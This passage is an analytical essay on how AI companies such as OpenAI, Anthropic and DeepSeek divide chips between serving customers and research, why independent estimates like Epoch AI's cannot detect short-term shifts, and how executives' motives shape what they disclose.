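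Hood's account is good evidence that a company short of chips sometimes turns down cloud revenue to protect its research, although some of the chips kept from Azure went to Copilot. She had a motive to present Azure's growth as the result of a choice, because Microsoft's share price was falling after the results, but executives can face legal penalties for misleading investors on an earnings call. She also gave a figure, while the AI labs have mostly given only qualitative descriptions.

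### From serving to one large training run

DeepSeek moved nodes from serving customers to research every night. Assembling a large training run is harder than taking nodes out of serving, because the run also needs them linked together and available for weeks. A lab therefore may not be able to assemble one as quickly as OpenAI met demand for images.

DeepSeek's nodes were probably better linked than most. Fourteen of the 144-chip groups that generated answers would have nearly as many chips as the 2,048-chip cluster that trained V3, though DeepSeek didn't say whether the groups had equally fast links to one another.

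The nodes were also available for only part of the day. A 60-day run on 2,048 chips needs about 2.9 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek's nodes were free from serving for an estimated 9,840 chip-hours a day. At that rate the run would take about 300 days, even if stopping and restarting each day took no time. DeepSeek could have finished sooner by keeping the nodes through the day, but then its customers would have lost service.

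Preparing a large training run takes people as well as chips. In his interview with Kantrowitz, Greg Brockman called building a new base model "a huge effort across many people in the company". He said he had spent most of his time over the previous 18 months on the GPU infrastructure and supporting the teams that build software for such runs. His account suggests the company probably can't start a large run on whatever machines are free in a given week, though adding chips to an existing run might take far less work.

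Colossus 1 shows why the direction of a move matters, because it was reportedly better suited to serving Anthropic's customers than to training Grok. Sora is much weaker evidence about moves from serving to training, because OpenAI apparently wanted most of Sora's chips for other products. Any chips OpenAI had reserved for the cancelled video model were already for research.

A lab whose serving chips are spread over several sites could still assemble a training cluster by moving customers between sites. If 20,000 closely linked chips in one building are serving customers, the lab can move those customers to scattered chips elsewhere and use the building for training. It can't finish the swap until the replacement chips are delivered or leased. Small experiments and reinforcement learning could use freed chips the same day, but setting up one large training run probably takes weeks unless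 the lab has already prepared a site.

### What independent estimates can detect

In an independent estimate, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

| Company | Period | Serving's share of compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 26% | $1.8bn of $6.8bn, from press reports |
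| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 40% | $2.7bn of $6.8bn, from press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Less than a third | Downing, from the filing |

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If that was split evenly between research and serving users, spending on serving rose from $1.8 billion to about $8.2 billion, while spending on research rose from $5 billion to about $8.2 billion. Research's share would then have fallen sharply even though its budget grew by more than 60%. Serving would have received about two-thirds of the added money, so OpenAI could have made this shift by adding new chips, without moving any away from research.

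Anthropic's split seems to have moved the other way, but its 2025 figure is rough. Epoch AI took projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, and treated the other 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. The same method gives 27% for the first half of 2026. The two companies therefore show no common shift toward either research or serving customers.

None of these estimates could reveal a shift that lasted a few weeks. If OpenAI had started with an even split in 2025 and moved a fifth of its research chips to serving for three weeks, serving's share for the year would have risen from 50% to about 50.6%. Moving half of the research chips for two months would have raised it to about 54%, which could still be described as "about evenly" split.

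Estimates of total computing capacity are imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia GPU, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For the end of 2024, its estimate based on spending is about a third higher than its estimate based on electrical power. Even a precise total wouldn't show how much computing power moved between research and serving users, because moving a chip from one use to the other doesn't change the total.

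Some figures for shorter periods are derived from annual ones. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025 by allocating the full-year cost in proportion to revenue. This is a sensible way to estimate profits, but the result would have been the same if OpenAI had moved many chips to serving users when it released GPT-5.

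Quarterly figures would show these shifts better if they separated research from serving users. If a company divided its computing power evenly between the two and research lent a fifth of its chips for three weeks, research's share for the quarter would fall by about 2.3 percentage points. That change might be noticeable at a company whose split is usually steady, but probably not at one whose costs and revenue rise by almost half in three months. Epoch AI's latest quarterly figure for Anthropic is a total that doesn't include this split.

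### How companies' motives distort the record

Executives gain from talking about shortages of computing power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the literal key* quotes a blog post tied to Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, in which Altman imagined having to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student. "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build," he wrote. Brockman told a conference in 2026 that the lab with the most compute would probably win. Big Technology noted that OpenAI had raised $122 billion that year, much of it for infrastructure.

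A company can also have a real shortage of chips while its fleet grows at record speed, because its uses for chips can still exceed its supply. Within months of the image surge, Altman was promising "well over 1 million GPUs online" by the end of 2025, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman needs 100 million AI GPUs worth $3 trillion*.

What companies leave out probably distorts the comparison more than what they exaggerate. Altman had little reason to hide OpenAI's March transfer, since users like to hear that a company put them first. A company that took chips from paying customers to finish a training run would have good reason to keep quiet or to blame the effects on high demand. Companies therefore likely underreport transfers towards research, which makes it look as if customers get priority more often than they do.

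Companies have to announce usage limits, but a limit doesn't prove that chips were short, because it can also control costs and abuse, as Anthropic's weekly cap did. Axios wrote that the labs have a "structural margin problem", because each additional customer adds to the cost of serving. A company with idle chips could still limit subscribers who cost more to serve than they pay.
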